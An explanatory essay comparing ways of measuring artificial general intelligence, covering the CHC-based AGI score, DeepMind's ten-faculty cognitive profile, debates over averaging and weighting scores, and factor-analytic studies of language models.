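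A system's mistakes can also reveal parts that its successes do not. Clancey, a NASA researcher, proposed strengthening the Newell Test by studying slips and other odd behaviour. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, both ACT-R models and people go wrong at the points where they must recall several goals. Two systems that both solve the puzzle may make different mistakes, which gives testers evidence about how each one works. This would not help with a hypothetical machine that also copied human mistakes, but real systems seldom match people so closely.

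### Lists as guides to design

Beaudoin defends architectural thinking mainly by arguing that definitions only summarise theories, which contain the scientific substance. He suggests that asking whether an AI is intelligent without a theory of intelligence is like asking whether an animal is healthy without a theory of physiology. A theory can also make a vague item more precise. Instead of giving motivation a single "strength", he distinguishes how persistently a motive competes for attention from how strongly it leads to action. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may keep having a horrifying thought but feel almost no inclination to act on it. An engineer could try to build or measure these two properties separately.

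Lists have guided design. Newell's list includes timing and changing environments, and as researchers who used ACT-R paid more attention to these two concerns, they had to add parts for perception and movement. Anderson and Lebiere reported that these additions fundamentally changed the architecture.

When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether one thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or another wrongly "believed" that the water was. Neither did. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. He concluded that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded. That ability would be useful in a heating system, whether or not it belongs in a definition of intelligence.

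## How do the current checklists turn abilities into a measurement?

To turn a list of abilities into a measurement, someone must choose which abilities to test, how to score them, and which people to compare an AI system with. Two recent lists make these choices in detail. Hendrycks and co-authors published theirs in October 2025 and add up the results into one percentage, the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published theirs in March 2026 and report a separate result for each ability. Both groups took their abilities from research on people, and Hendrycks and co-authors relied on one psychological theory in particular.

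### How psychologists sorted human abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but scores on some tests are more closely related than scores on others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, but is only a little more likely than average to be good at picturing a shape from another angle. Psychologists measure these links with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method of looking for a few underlying factors that would explain many correlations.

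Suppose that a thousand people take six tests, in three pairs. Two tests measure knowledge (vocabulary and history), two involve shapes (turning them and folding them in the mind), and two involve short-term recall (of digits and of words). The tests in each pair correlate at 0.64, while tests from different pairs correlate at only 0.32. An analyst could explain these invented figures as follows:

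1. Each pair reflects one factor: knowledge, visual processing or short-term memory. If every test correlates at 0.8 with its own factor, the two tests in a pair should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do.
2. If the three factors had nothing to do with each other, tests from different pairs would not correlate at all. The figure of 0.32 comes out right if the factors correlate with each other at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
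3. A single higher factor can explain the links between the three. If each of them correlates with it at about 0.71, they should correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory sorts human abilities into three layers of this kind. The bottom layer contains *narrow abilities*, such as remembering a short list. The middle layer contains *broad abilities*, such as visual processing, which correspond to the factors in step 1. The top layer is the *general factor*, or *g*. The theory is named after Raymond Cattell, who separated reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge; his student John Horn, who added more broad abilities; and John Carroll, who published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results in 1993. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time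 now follow the theory, openly or not.

Psychologists still argue about *g*, because the correlations could come from one general ability or from several processes that many tests share. Horn never accepted that *g* was a real ability. Factor analysis also depends on differences between people, so it can miss an ability that is essential to human life if nearly everyone has it. Almost every adult can tell a face from a teapot, for example, so a test of this would give nearly everyone the same score and correlate with nothing.

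### The AGI score

Hendrycks and co-authors, who include the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, adapted the theory's broad abilities into ten components, each worth 10% of the total. They do not use the general factor in the calculation. They also give no extra weight to reasoning about new problems. Tests of this ability predict people's results on other mental tests well, but the same may not hold for AI systems. They treat the relative importance of the ten components as unknown.

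The table has one example task for each component, along with the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Component | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
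| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft that the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
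| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%. Ten of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, according to the paper, it could not handle images or sound at all. So a third of the gain came from new kinds of input and output. Reasoning and mathematics contributed another 13 points, which is better evidence that GPT-5 thinks better than GPT-4.

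The score for each component is capped, so strength in one task cannot make up for weakness in another. Both models got three points for speed, one each for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. A model that reads a hundred times faster than a person still gets only one point for reading speed, and it loses a point if it is slow with a mouse.

The paper describes tasks that anyone can try on a system, judging the answers with the best tests available at the time. No computer program can mark the whole test. For many tasks, the paper suggests existing exams and pass marks. Science, for example, is worth two points, and a system earns both by getting the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school students take for college credit, in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. A system that knew no chemistry could still get full marks for science, because the test is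 meant to check for substantial knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject.

The checklist is also designed to keep a system from passing by memory or bluff. Graders are advised to reword questions or find similar new ones, and some questions have no answer. In one working memory task, a system watches a film of up to three hours and then answers questions about it. After *Star Wars*, the grader asks for Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count according to Ben Kenobi, and the correct reply is that the film never mentions it.

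### How GPT-5 got 7% for reasoning

The component for on-the-spot reasoning has five parts, each with its own test.

| Part | Suggested test | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Induction | Raven's Progressive Matrices, compared with people's results | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Theory of mind (working out what others believe) | At least 87.5% on one test and 85.4% on another | 2% | 0% | 2% |
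| Planning | At least 90% on a test of everyday plans and on one of stacking blocks | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Adaptation | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In Raven's matrices, a person studies a grid of patterns with one missing, works out the rule and chooses the piece that fits. Hendrycks and co-authors keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in a visual version and a verbal version. For each version, they average a system's percentile over the two sets. They give no points for a result below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile up to the 90th, and two points above that, for a maximum of four across both versions.

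GPT-5's two points could mean that it did extremely well in words and below average in pictures, or fairly well in both. Those would be quite different systems, but even this sub-score does not distinguish them.

In the card-sorting test, a person has to sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape without being told the rule. They learn only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 got no credit for this task. The paper relates it to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unexplained games on which the best models of late 2026 score close to 100%. The ability those scores demonstrate is worth at most one of the checklist's 100 points.

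The pass marks also make low scores harder to interpret. A model that gets 89% on the test of everyday plans receives the same zero for planning as one that fails every question. GPT-4 may therefore have solved some of the reasoning problems even though it scored 0% for reasoning.

### What a score of 100% would mean

Under this definition, a system is an AGI if it scores 100%. The standard is a single well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. But "well-educated" here means "highly proficient" across everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. Some pass marks are demanding for a human. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among test takers, and full marks in mathematics require multivariable calculus.

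A lawyer who has forgotten all her calculus and does better than 80% of people on Raven's matrices would lose two points for calculus and two for induction, so she could score at most 96%. Most people would still call her a well-educated adult. A score of 100% is therefore good evidence that a system matches a well-educated adult on the listed abilities, but many people who would ordinarily be called well-educated would score lower.

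The paper acknowledges several other limits. It warns that the total score could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so it recommends publishing the scores for all ten components alongside the total. It also accepts that other weights would be reasonable and that graders may reach different scores, which readers would have to judge for themselves. Its examples are in English, and some assume familiarity with American culture. It leaves out physical skills and touch to measure the mind and not the quality of a machine's body.

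The list also gives little indication of a system's effect on the economy. A system could score 100% without the specialised knowledge needed for particular jobs, and the paper does not offer the score as a forecast of automation. It has a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both released before 2026. Anyone can grade a newer model, but the total would be strictly comparable with the original two only if the new grader judged borderline answers the same way. Outside graders also cannot use the paper's private sets of Raven's matrices, so they need a substitute for that test, which accounts for four of the hundred points.

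### DeepMind's cognitive profile

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier attempts, including the AGI score, did not cover the whole of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with human performance. They also drew on a wider range of research than CHC theory does. Besides test results, it includes laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. They propose ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

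- *perception*: taking in information such as images, sound and text
- *generation*: producing text, speech or actions
- *attention*: concentrating on what matters
- *learning*: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- *memory*: keeping information and retrieving it
- *reasoning*: drawing valid conclusions
- *metacognition*: knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- *executive functions*: planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks

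The other two, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, are composite because they require several basic faculties at once. A tenant negotiating the rent, for example, has to notice the landlord's tone, remember what the neighbours pay and plan the next offer. The researchers included composite faculties because a system might do well on each basic faculty separately but combine them badly.

An appendix divides the faculties into smaller abilities. Memory, for instance, includes knowing facts, recalling particular events, remembering to do something at the right moment (such as buying milk when at the shop), and forgetting outdated information. The researchers are interested in how much a system can remember, for how long, and how accurately. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because that division reflects how human brains work and may not suit machines.

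They also separate learning from memory, so a system that cannot take in a new fact has a different problem from one that takes it in and later loses it. On the 2025 list, either problem would lower the score for long-term memory storage. The distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, though the researchers admit that the two may be hard to test separately in practice.

The evaluation has three stages:

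1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability as far as possible, and vary in format and difficulty. They should also be *held out*, or kept private from developers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma.
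3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms. The ten results form its *cognitive profile*.

If a system did better on memory than 620 of a thousand people tested, it would be at the 62nd percentile for memory. Each component of the AGI score instead counts the pass marks a system reached, so GPT-5's seven points out of ten for reasoning do not put it at the 70th percentile.

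DeepMind's researchers don't add the ten percentiles together, so they don't have to weight the faculties against each other. But they still need one result for each faculty, which means deciding, for example, how much a test of facts should count towards memory compared with a test of personal events. They suggest either combining the task results directly or using a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is.

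They also want every result to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a badly written prompt can lower its score. A more basic problem is *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is named after. For example, a memory test with long, confusing instructions might mostly measure reading comprehension.

The framework sets no score at which a system becomes an AGI. The researchers discuss three possible profiles: below the human median on at least one faculty, above the median on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten. Even in the last case, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. But they argue that a system lagging behind people in any of the ten faculties would clearly lack the generality of human intelligence.

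Being above the median on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being above it on any one. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it, since the chance for each faculty is one half. Research on *g* has found that human abilities are positively correlated, so the real proportion would be larger. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system with that profile would be more consistent than most people, even if none of its individual results were remarkable.

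### Why motivation is not on the list

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from its *propensities*, or what it tends to do. Propensities include how willing it is to take risks, how it treats people and how well its behaviour fits human values. They consider these important for deciding whether a system is safe to release, but measure them separately from the ten faculties. A capable system that does nothing until someone gives it a task could therefore have an excellent profile.

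The framework lists "goal setting and maintenance" among the executive functions, so it tests whether a system *can* set goals. But it does not require the system to set them without being asked. A robot that moved a cup away from the edge of a table only when told to could still do well.

Speed is separate too, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The researchers still want testers to record it for every faculty, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They also prefer testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, to trying to isolate the model inside it.

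### A competition to write the tests

Good tests already existed for some of the ten faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but not for others. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a public competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. Entrants had about a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in total, with two prizes of $10,000 for each of these faculties and four grand prizes of $25,000, and planned to announce the results on 1 June.

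One of the winners was Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions. Its co-creator, zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the target changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In one run, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but kept building.

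The other games are simplified Pokémon battles, in which the player must learn which creatures beat which. The model Qwen3-30B found an excellent match on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures until about turn 13. By then the game had reversed the rules, and this time the model didn't explore enough. Both failures look like what people would call poor executive control. They are more informative than a low total score because they show where the model's strategy went wrong.

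zxsimon is cautious about what the games show. Only five people tried them. All five found the battles easy, but that is far from the large, representative sample that DeepMind's framework requires. The wording of a prompt can change how well a model performs, and nobody has shown that success in these games predicts success in real work. Anyone can also play the games online, which makes it harder to keep them held out.

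zxsimon also submitted a test of metacognition based on a different idea. Asking a model how confident it is may reveal little, because the model might not act on the number it gives. A bet can be more revealing. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4, and declining to answer costs nothing. A player who wants to make money should answer only if the chance of being right is above 80%. If a model answers such questions and is right only half the time, it is overconfident, whatever it says about itself.

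Another entry on metacognition, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), compared seven models on 100 items, with three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 0.58, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.53. The leaderboard ranks only models, so it does not show whether 0.58 is above or below what a typical person would score. DeepMind's framework requires that comparison to turn a test result into part of a profile.

The judging also drew criticism. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that readers of the forum Hacker News accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work. The article is second-hand and does not establish that the accusation is true, and an AI-written test could still be a good one. But the complaint is a reason to take seriously the framework's requirement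 for independent checking, which a jury with many entries may not be able to provide.

Other researchers have started to use the ten faculties to show what a piece of software affects. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes an add-on for regulating an AI agent's simulated emotions. It relates the add-on to all ten faculties but has measurements for only two, metacognition and executive functions. This is a sensible use of the list, though it is much less than a full evaluation.

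DeepMind launched another public test, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. It consists of 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and is meant to check whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The exam addresses the problem of answers that vary between attempts, but it doesn't measure the ten faculties. DeepMind's March paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Profiling a real one would require tests of all ten faculties and a large group of people to take them.

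### The two lists side by side

| | AGI score (2025) | DeepMind's framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the abilities | Mainly CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Knowledge | Three components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics | Mostly part of memory |
| Memory and learning | Working memory, storage and retrieval | Memory and learning, with working memory under executive functions |
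| Reasoning | One component, which includes planning | Reasoning and problem solving, with planning under executive functions |
| Sight and hearing | Two components | Part of perception |
| Attention and metacognition | No separate components | Two faculties |
| Social ability | Spread across several components | One composite faculty |
| Speed | 10% of the total | Measured separately |
| Physical movement | Excluded | Part of generation |
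| Motivation | Not included | Propensities measured separately, but goal setting included |
| Human reference | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Scoring rule | Points for reaching pass marks, added up to 100% | A percentile for each faculty, with no total |
| What counts as AGI | 100% | No set threshold, but lagging behind people in any faculty rules out human-level generality |
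| Published results | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Hypothetical profiles only |

The two lists can give different results for the same system. A system that gives excellent answers to everything but takes several hours over each could lose all ten points for speed, and so would not be an AGI under the 2025 definition. On DeepMind's profile, it could still outperform nearly everyone on all ten faculties, with its slowness noted separately.

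A system that was fast and knowledgeable but a poor judge of its own limits would have the opposite problem. DeepMind's profile would show a weakness in metacognition, and the researchers would conclude that the system lacked human-level generality. The AGI score has no component for metacognition. It reserves four points for avoiding invented facts, and the system would probably lose some of them, but it could still score 100% if it knew the answers to the grader's questions.

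## Can the abilities be added up, and do human tests work on machines?

*A Definition of AGI* adds ten results into one percentage, while DeepMind's framework keeps its ten separate. Adding up scores is routine in human testing. An IQ score, for example, combines several subtests, which works tolerably well because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. The total is therefore a fair guide to the parts, and modest changes to the weights make little difference. A total is harder to interpret for an AI system that is excellent at some things and hopeless at others.

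### A zero inside an average

GPT-5's ten component scores, as fractions of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.57, the published 57%. The zero is for long-term memory storage. A system that scored 0.57 on every component would get the same overall score, but it would be much worse than GPT-5 at mathematics and much better at remembering what someone told it yesterday.

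An ordinary average is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root, is much less so. GPT-5 scored zero on at least one ability, which makes its geometric mean 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging scores can make a system look general even when it fails completely at something essential. Human abilities depend on each other (reasoning depends on working memory, for example), and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. Fourati would therefore require "coherent sufficiency", or adequate ability in every area.

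The objection to averaging applies only to partial scores. *A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100%, which no system can reach with a zero in any ability, so averaging cannot turn a system without memory into an AGI. But averaging does affect how people read a score of 57%, which sounds like a little more than halfway to AGI.

### Between the average and the weakest ability

Fourati's alternative uses *generalised means*, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

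M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n results. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. With very large negative values of p, only the lowest result matters. The table compares two imaginary systems with two abilities each.

| Results | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Lowest result |
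|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives a much lower score to a system with uneven abilities but doesn't change the score of one whose abilities are all equal. Fourati applies it to the first version of the AGI scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

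These figures depend on how zeros are handled and on the range of p. Raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001, which is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% and not 0. With GPT-5's revised results, a replacement of 0.001 would give a geometric mean of 31%, and one of 0.000000001 would give 8%. The coherence-based measure changes less, from about 22% with true zeros to 28% with 0.001. It is more sensitive to the range of p. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 45%, and there is no obvious reason to start at −1. Fourati chose the range as a compromise between means that hide serious weaknesses and means that fall almost to zero for any uneven system.

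As support, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of the model got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. Harder puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 score without making the model any less coherent.

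A more serious difficulty is that strict means depend heavily on how the list is divided. Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory has a broad factor covering both the storage and retrieval of long-term memories. If the AGI score had one component for both, GPT-5 would get 0.2 for it and would no longer have a zero. With no change in GPT-5 itself, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

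Finer divisions have the opposite effect. In an appendix, Fourati applies geometric means within each component as well. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning then falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if its parts count equally, because the model scored zero on the card-sorting test. Its score for hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing, because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Fourati takes this as a sign that the published results are inflated, but it is at least as much a sign that any long enough list will include something a system can't do.

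The same is true of people. An adult blind from birth would score 0 for visual processing, so her geometric mean would be 0 however good her reasoning, memory and mathematics were. Few people would accept that as a measure of her general intelligence.

Fourati does not think any single number is enough, and recommends publishing the average alongside the stricter measures. A large gap between them shows that a system's abilities are uneven, but the ten separate results are needed to show which ability is missing.

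### Would different weights help?

Changing the weights is another way to make a lack of memory count for more. Reynolds argues that equal weights are not neutral, because they imply that every ability matters equally. A slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time, but a system that keeps nothing from one session to the next can't build on its experience. Reynolds thinks such a system lacks something "constitutive" of general intelligence.

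The argument rests on a comparison with biological species. Members of a species share many traits, and mechanisms such as reproduction keep those traits together. Philosophers call such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*. If general intelligence is a cluster of this kind, some abilities hold it together more than others and deserve more weight. To identify them, researchers would ideally damage one ability at a time and measure how much the others declined. This would be unethical in people and difficult in an AI system whose internal workings researchers can't access.

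Reynolds therefore starts from human test data and gives more weight to abilities that correlate more strongly with the general factor, *g*. These data determine 60% to 90% of each weight. The rest comes from a judgement about which abilities depend on which. The table lists Reynolds's example weights and the points that GPT-5 would earn with them.

| Component | Reynolds's weight | GPT-5's points |
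|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14 | 9.8 |
| General knowledge | 13 | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 13.0 |
| Working memory | 12 | 4.8 |
| Reading and writing | 12 | 12.0 |
| Visual processing | 8 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7 | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7 | 2.8 |
| Speed | 6 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **63.9** |

GPT-5's total rises from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. GPT-5 now loses seven points for its missing memory instead of ten. Much of the weight taken from memory, sight, hearing and speed goes to knowledge, reading and mathematics, where GPT-5 gets nearly full marks.

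This is the opposite of what we would expect from Reynolds's argument about memory, probably because a correlation with *g* reflects differences between people, and nearly all people can form lasting memories. Similarly, a petrol car can't run without a fuel tank, even though the size of the tank may have little to do with the car's top speed.

Better weights would not solve the problem, because a zero on one component removes only that component's weight from the total. Lowering GPT-5's score to 24%, the figure from the coherence-based measure, would require giving storage about 62% of the total weight and sharing the rest equally among the other nine components. A system that could store memories perfectly and do nothing else would then score about 62%, far above GPT-5.

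If lacking an ability should rule a system out, setting a minimum for that ability is simpler. DeepMind's framework is similar in that a system that lags behind people in any of the framework's ten faculties does not qualify as having human-level generality. Elsewhere in the paper, Reynolds also avoids weighted sums, using a geometric mean to combine three measures of how stable a system's abilities are.

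Reynolds describes the weights as illustrative and expects other researchers to choose differently. Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight total with a range of totals under other defensible weights. As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than ten points indicates an uneven system, while a difference of less than five means that equal weights did little harm. GPT-5's difference of seven points falls in between. A range would at least discourage readers from treating a change of one or two points as important.

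### Do AI models vary as people do?

CHC theory describes how test scores vary between people. Researchers have looked for the same pattern among AI models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests.

Ilić and Gignac reported an early large study in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they took the scores of 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

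The models' scores on all the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Doing well on one test was therefore a stronger sign of doing well on the others for models than for people.

However, the four broad abilities did not appear. When Ilić and Gignac fitted the structure that CHC theory predicts, the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading and at only 0.45 with one of the other reasoning tests.

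More recent studies have also found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explained 75% of the variation among 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a factor that explained almost 70% of the variation, and detected up to two others. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation between them. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyzed public leaderboards and also found a single general factor, along with an extra link between two tests that both require a lot of knowledge.

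A strong general factor can arise without a general ability. If a teacher gives children aged 5 to 15 a spelling test and a long-jump competition, the results will correlate, because older children are better at both. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* why something similar may happen with models. Developers build each new model to improve on the last, so early models are bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at nearly everything. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on well-known tests.

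Krakauer checked part of this explanation. Among 19 models with results on the same five tests, one factor explained 90% of the variation. It still explained 77% after he allowed for steady improvement over time, so release dates account for some of the factor's strength, but not most of it.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects a model's size, meaning how many adjustable numbers it has. When Kearns built a statistical model that treated size separately from ability, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit to the test results improved. Ilić and Gignac had found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and size, which is substantial but low enough that other causes, such as better training data, could also matter considerably.

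The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer finds that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among later ones, when models that reason in long written steps had arrived. That would make sense if developers had begun to specialise. But the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

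After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found that competition mathematics went together with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. CHC theory would put both kinds of mathematics in the same group. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer reads as specialisation beneath the general factor. But this may largely result from the calculation itself, since subtracting a factor to which five tests contribute almost equally pushes the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Only the pattern of which tests go together is informative, and it is based on 19 models.

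None of this does much to justify the AGI score's total. The large studies rely mostly on written tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and none is known to test whether a model remembers a conversation a day later. If every model scored zero on such a test, factor analysis would not detect the ability, just as it does not detect abilities that nearly every person has. So models could show a strong general factor on existing tests and still have no memory storage.

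A general factor is also a property of a group. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "AGI" for the tendency of AI systems' abilities to rise and fall together, however strong or weak those abilities are. By that definition, a group of weak chatbots could show general intelligence if the slightly better ones were slightly better at everything. That tendency may be worth studying, but it doesn't show whether a particular system can do what a person can.

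Hendrycks and co-authors can reply that they use CHC theory to classify human abilities, not to make claims about how models differ from each other. This is a good reply because their definition compares an AI system with a person, but it means the theory gives their definition less support. A century of factor analysis is evidence that certain abilities are distinct in people, but not that a machine with all of those abilities would lack nothing important.

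### Disagreement about the human theory

Not all psychologists accept CHC theory, even for people. *A Definition of AGI* calls it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also cites work on its limitations, including a 2019 paper by Canivez and Youngstrom. They, among others, doubt that separate scores for the broad abilities add much information beyond the overall score. Other critics say the theory makes few falsifiable predictions and relies too heavily on one family of tests. Reynolds, who uses the theory, concedes that it describes how abilities group together without explaining why.

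Separate scores may add little for most people because most people's abilities are fairly even. GPT-5's are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so this is not a reason to ignore its separate scores. The criticism is a stronger objection to the choice of ten components. If psychologists are unsure how many broad abilities people have, there is no strong reason to give each of these ten exactly a tenth of the total.

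### What a human test measures in a machine

Tests made for people rely on facts about people that nobody needs to check each time. A student who gets top marks in calculus can almost certainly count the people in a photograph, so calculus exams don't test this. An examiner couldn't assume the same of GPT-5, which has full marks for mathematics but only half marks for visual perception, a category that includes such tasks.

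*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is an "ontological error" to treat AI scores on human tests as measurements of human traits like intelligence or personality. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, and somebody would have to show that it measures the same thing in a machine. The paper calls for new tests designed for AI. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*, which adapts human tests.

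The two positions are closer than they seem. The objection is strongest against giving a chatbot an IQ test and reporting its IQ, because an IQ is meant to indicate many abilities that the test does not include. A long list of tasks relies less on inferring untested abilities, since it tests mathematics and visual perception separately. It still requires some inference, for example when top grades in two science exams are taken to show a general knowledge of science.

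François Chollet raised an older worry in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). If developers know what kind of task a human intelligence test contains, they can work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, which then passes because of the developers' intelligence. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests in much this way. Chollet concluded that AI tests should borrow psychologists' methods but not their questions, and should measure the ability to learn new skills rather than acquired knowledge.

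Applying that advice to the AGI score would presumably remove general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from these three components. On the other seven, GPT-5 scores 28 out of 70 (40%) and GPT-4 scores 9 (13%). Someone who wants to know whether a system can learn a new job may prefer these figures. But a definition based on a well-educated adult can hardly leave out everything such a person has learned.

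### Guessable and published questions

Even a well-chosen test can contain bad questions. One reader of *A Definition of AGI* on the forum LessWrong tried some of its examples on a DeepSeek model without showing it the films or pictures they referred to. The model answered one question correctly in two of three attempts, from memory and the wording alone, and failed another all three times. When asked about *Star Wars*, it first answered for a different film in the series, then answered correctly after the reader specified the film. In a question about a picture, it guessed one of the figures correctly but got an animal wrong.

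This trial shows that some of the questions can measure something other than vision, but it was informal and covered only a few questions, so it does not show how many points a model could gain by guessing. Testers can screen the questions fairly easily by asking each one with and without the film and dropping any that a model can answer without it.

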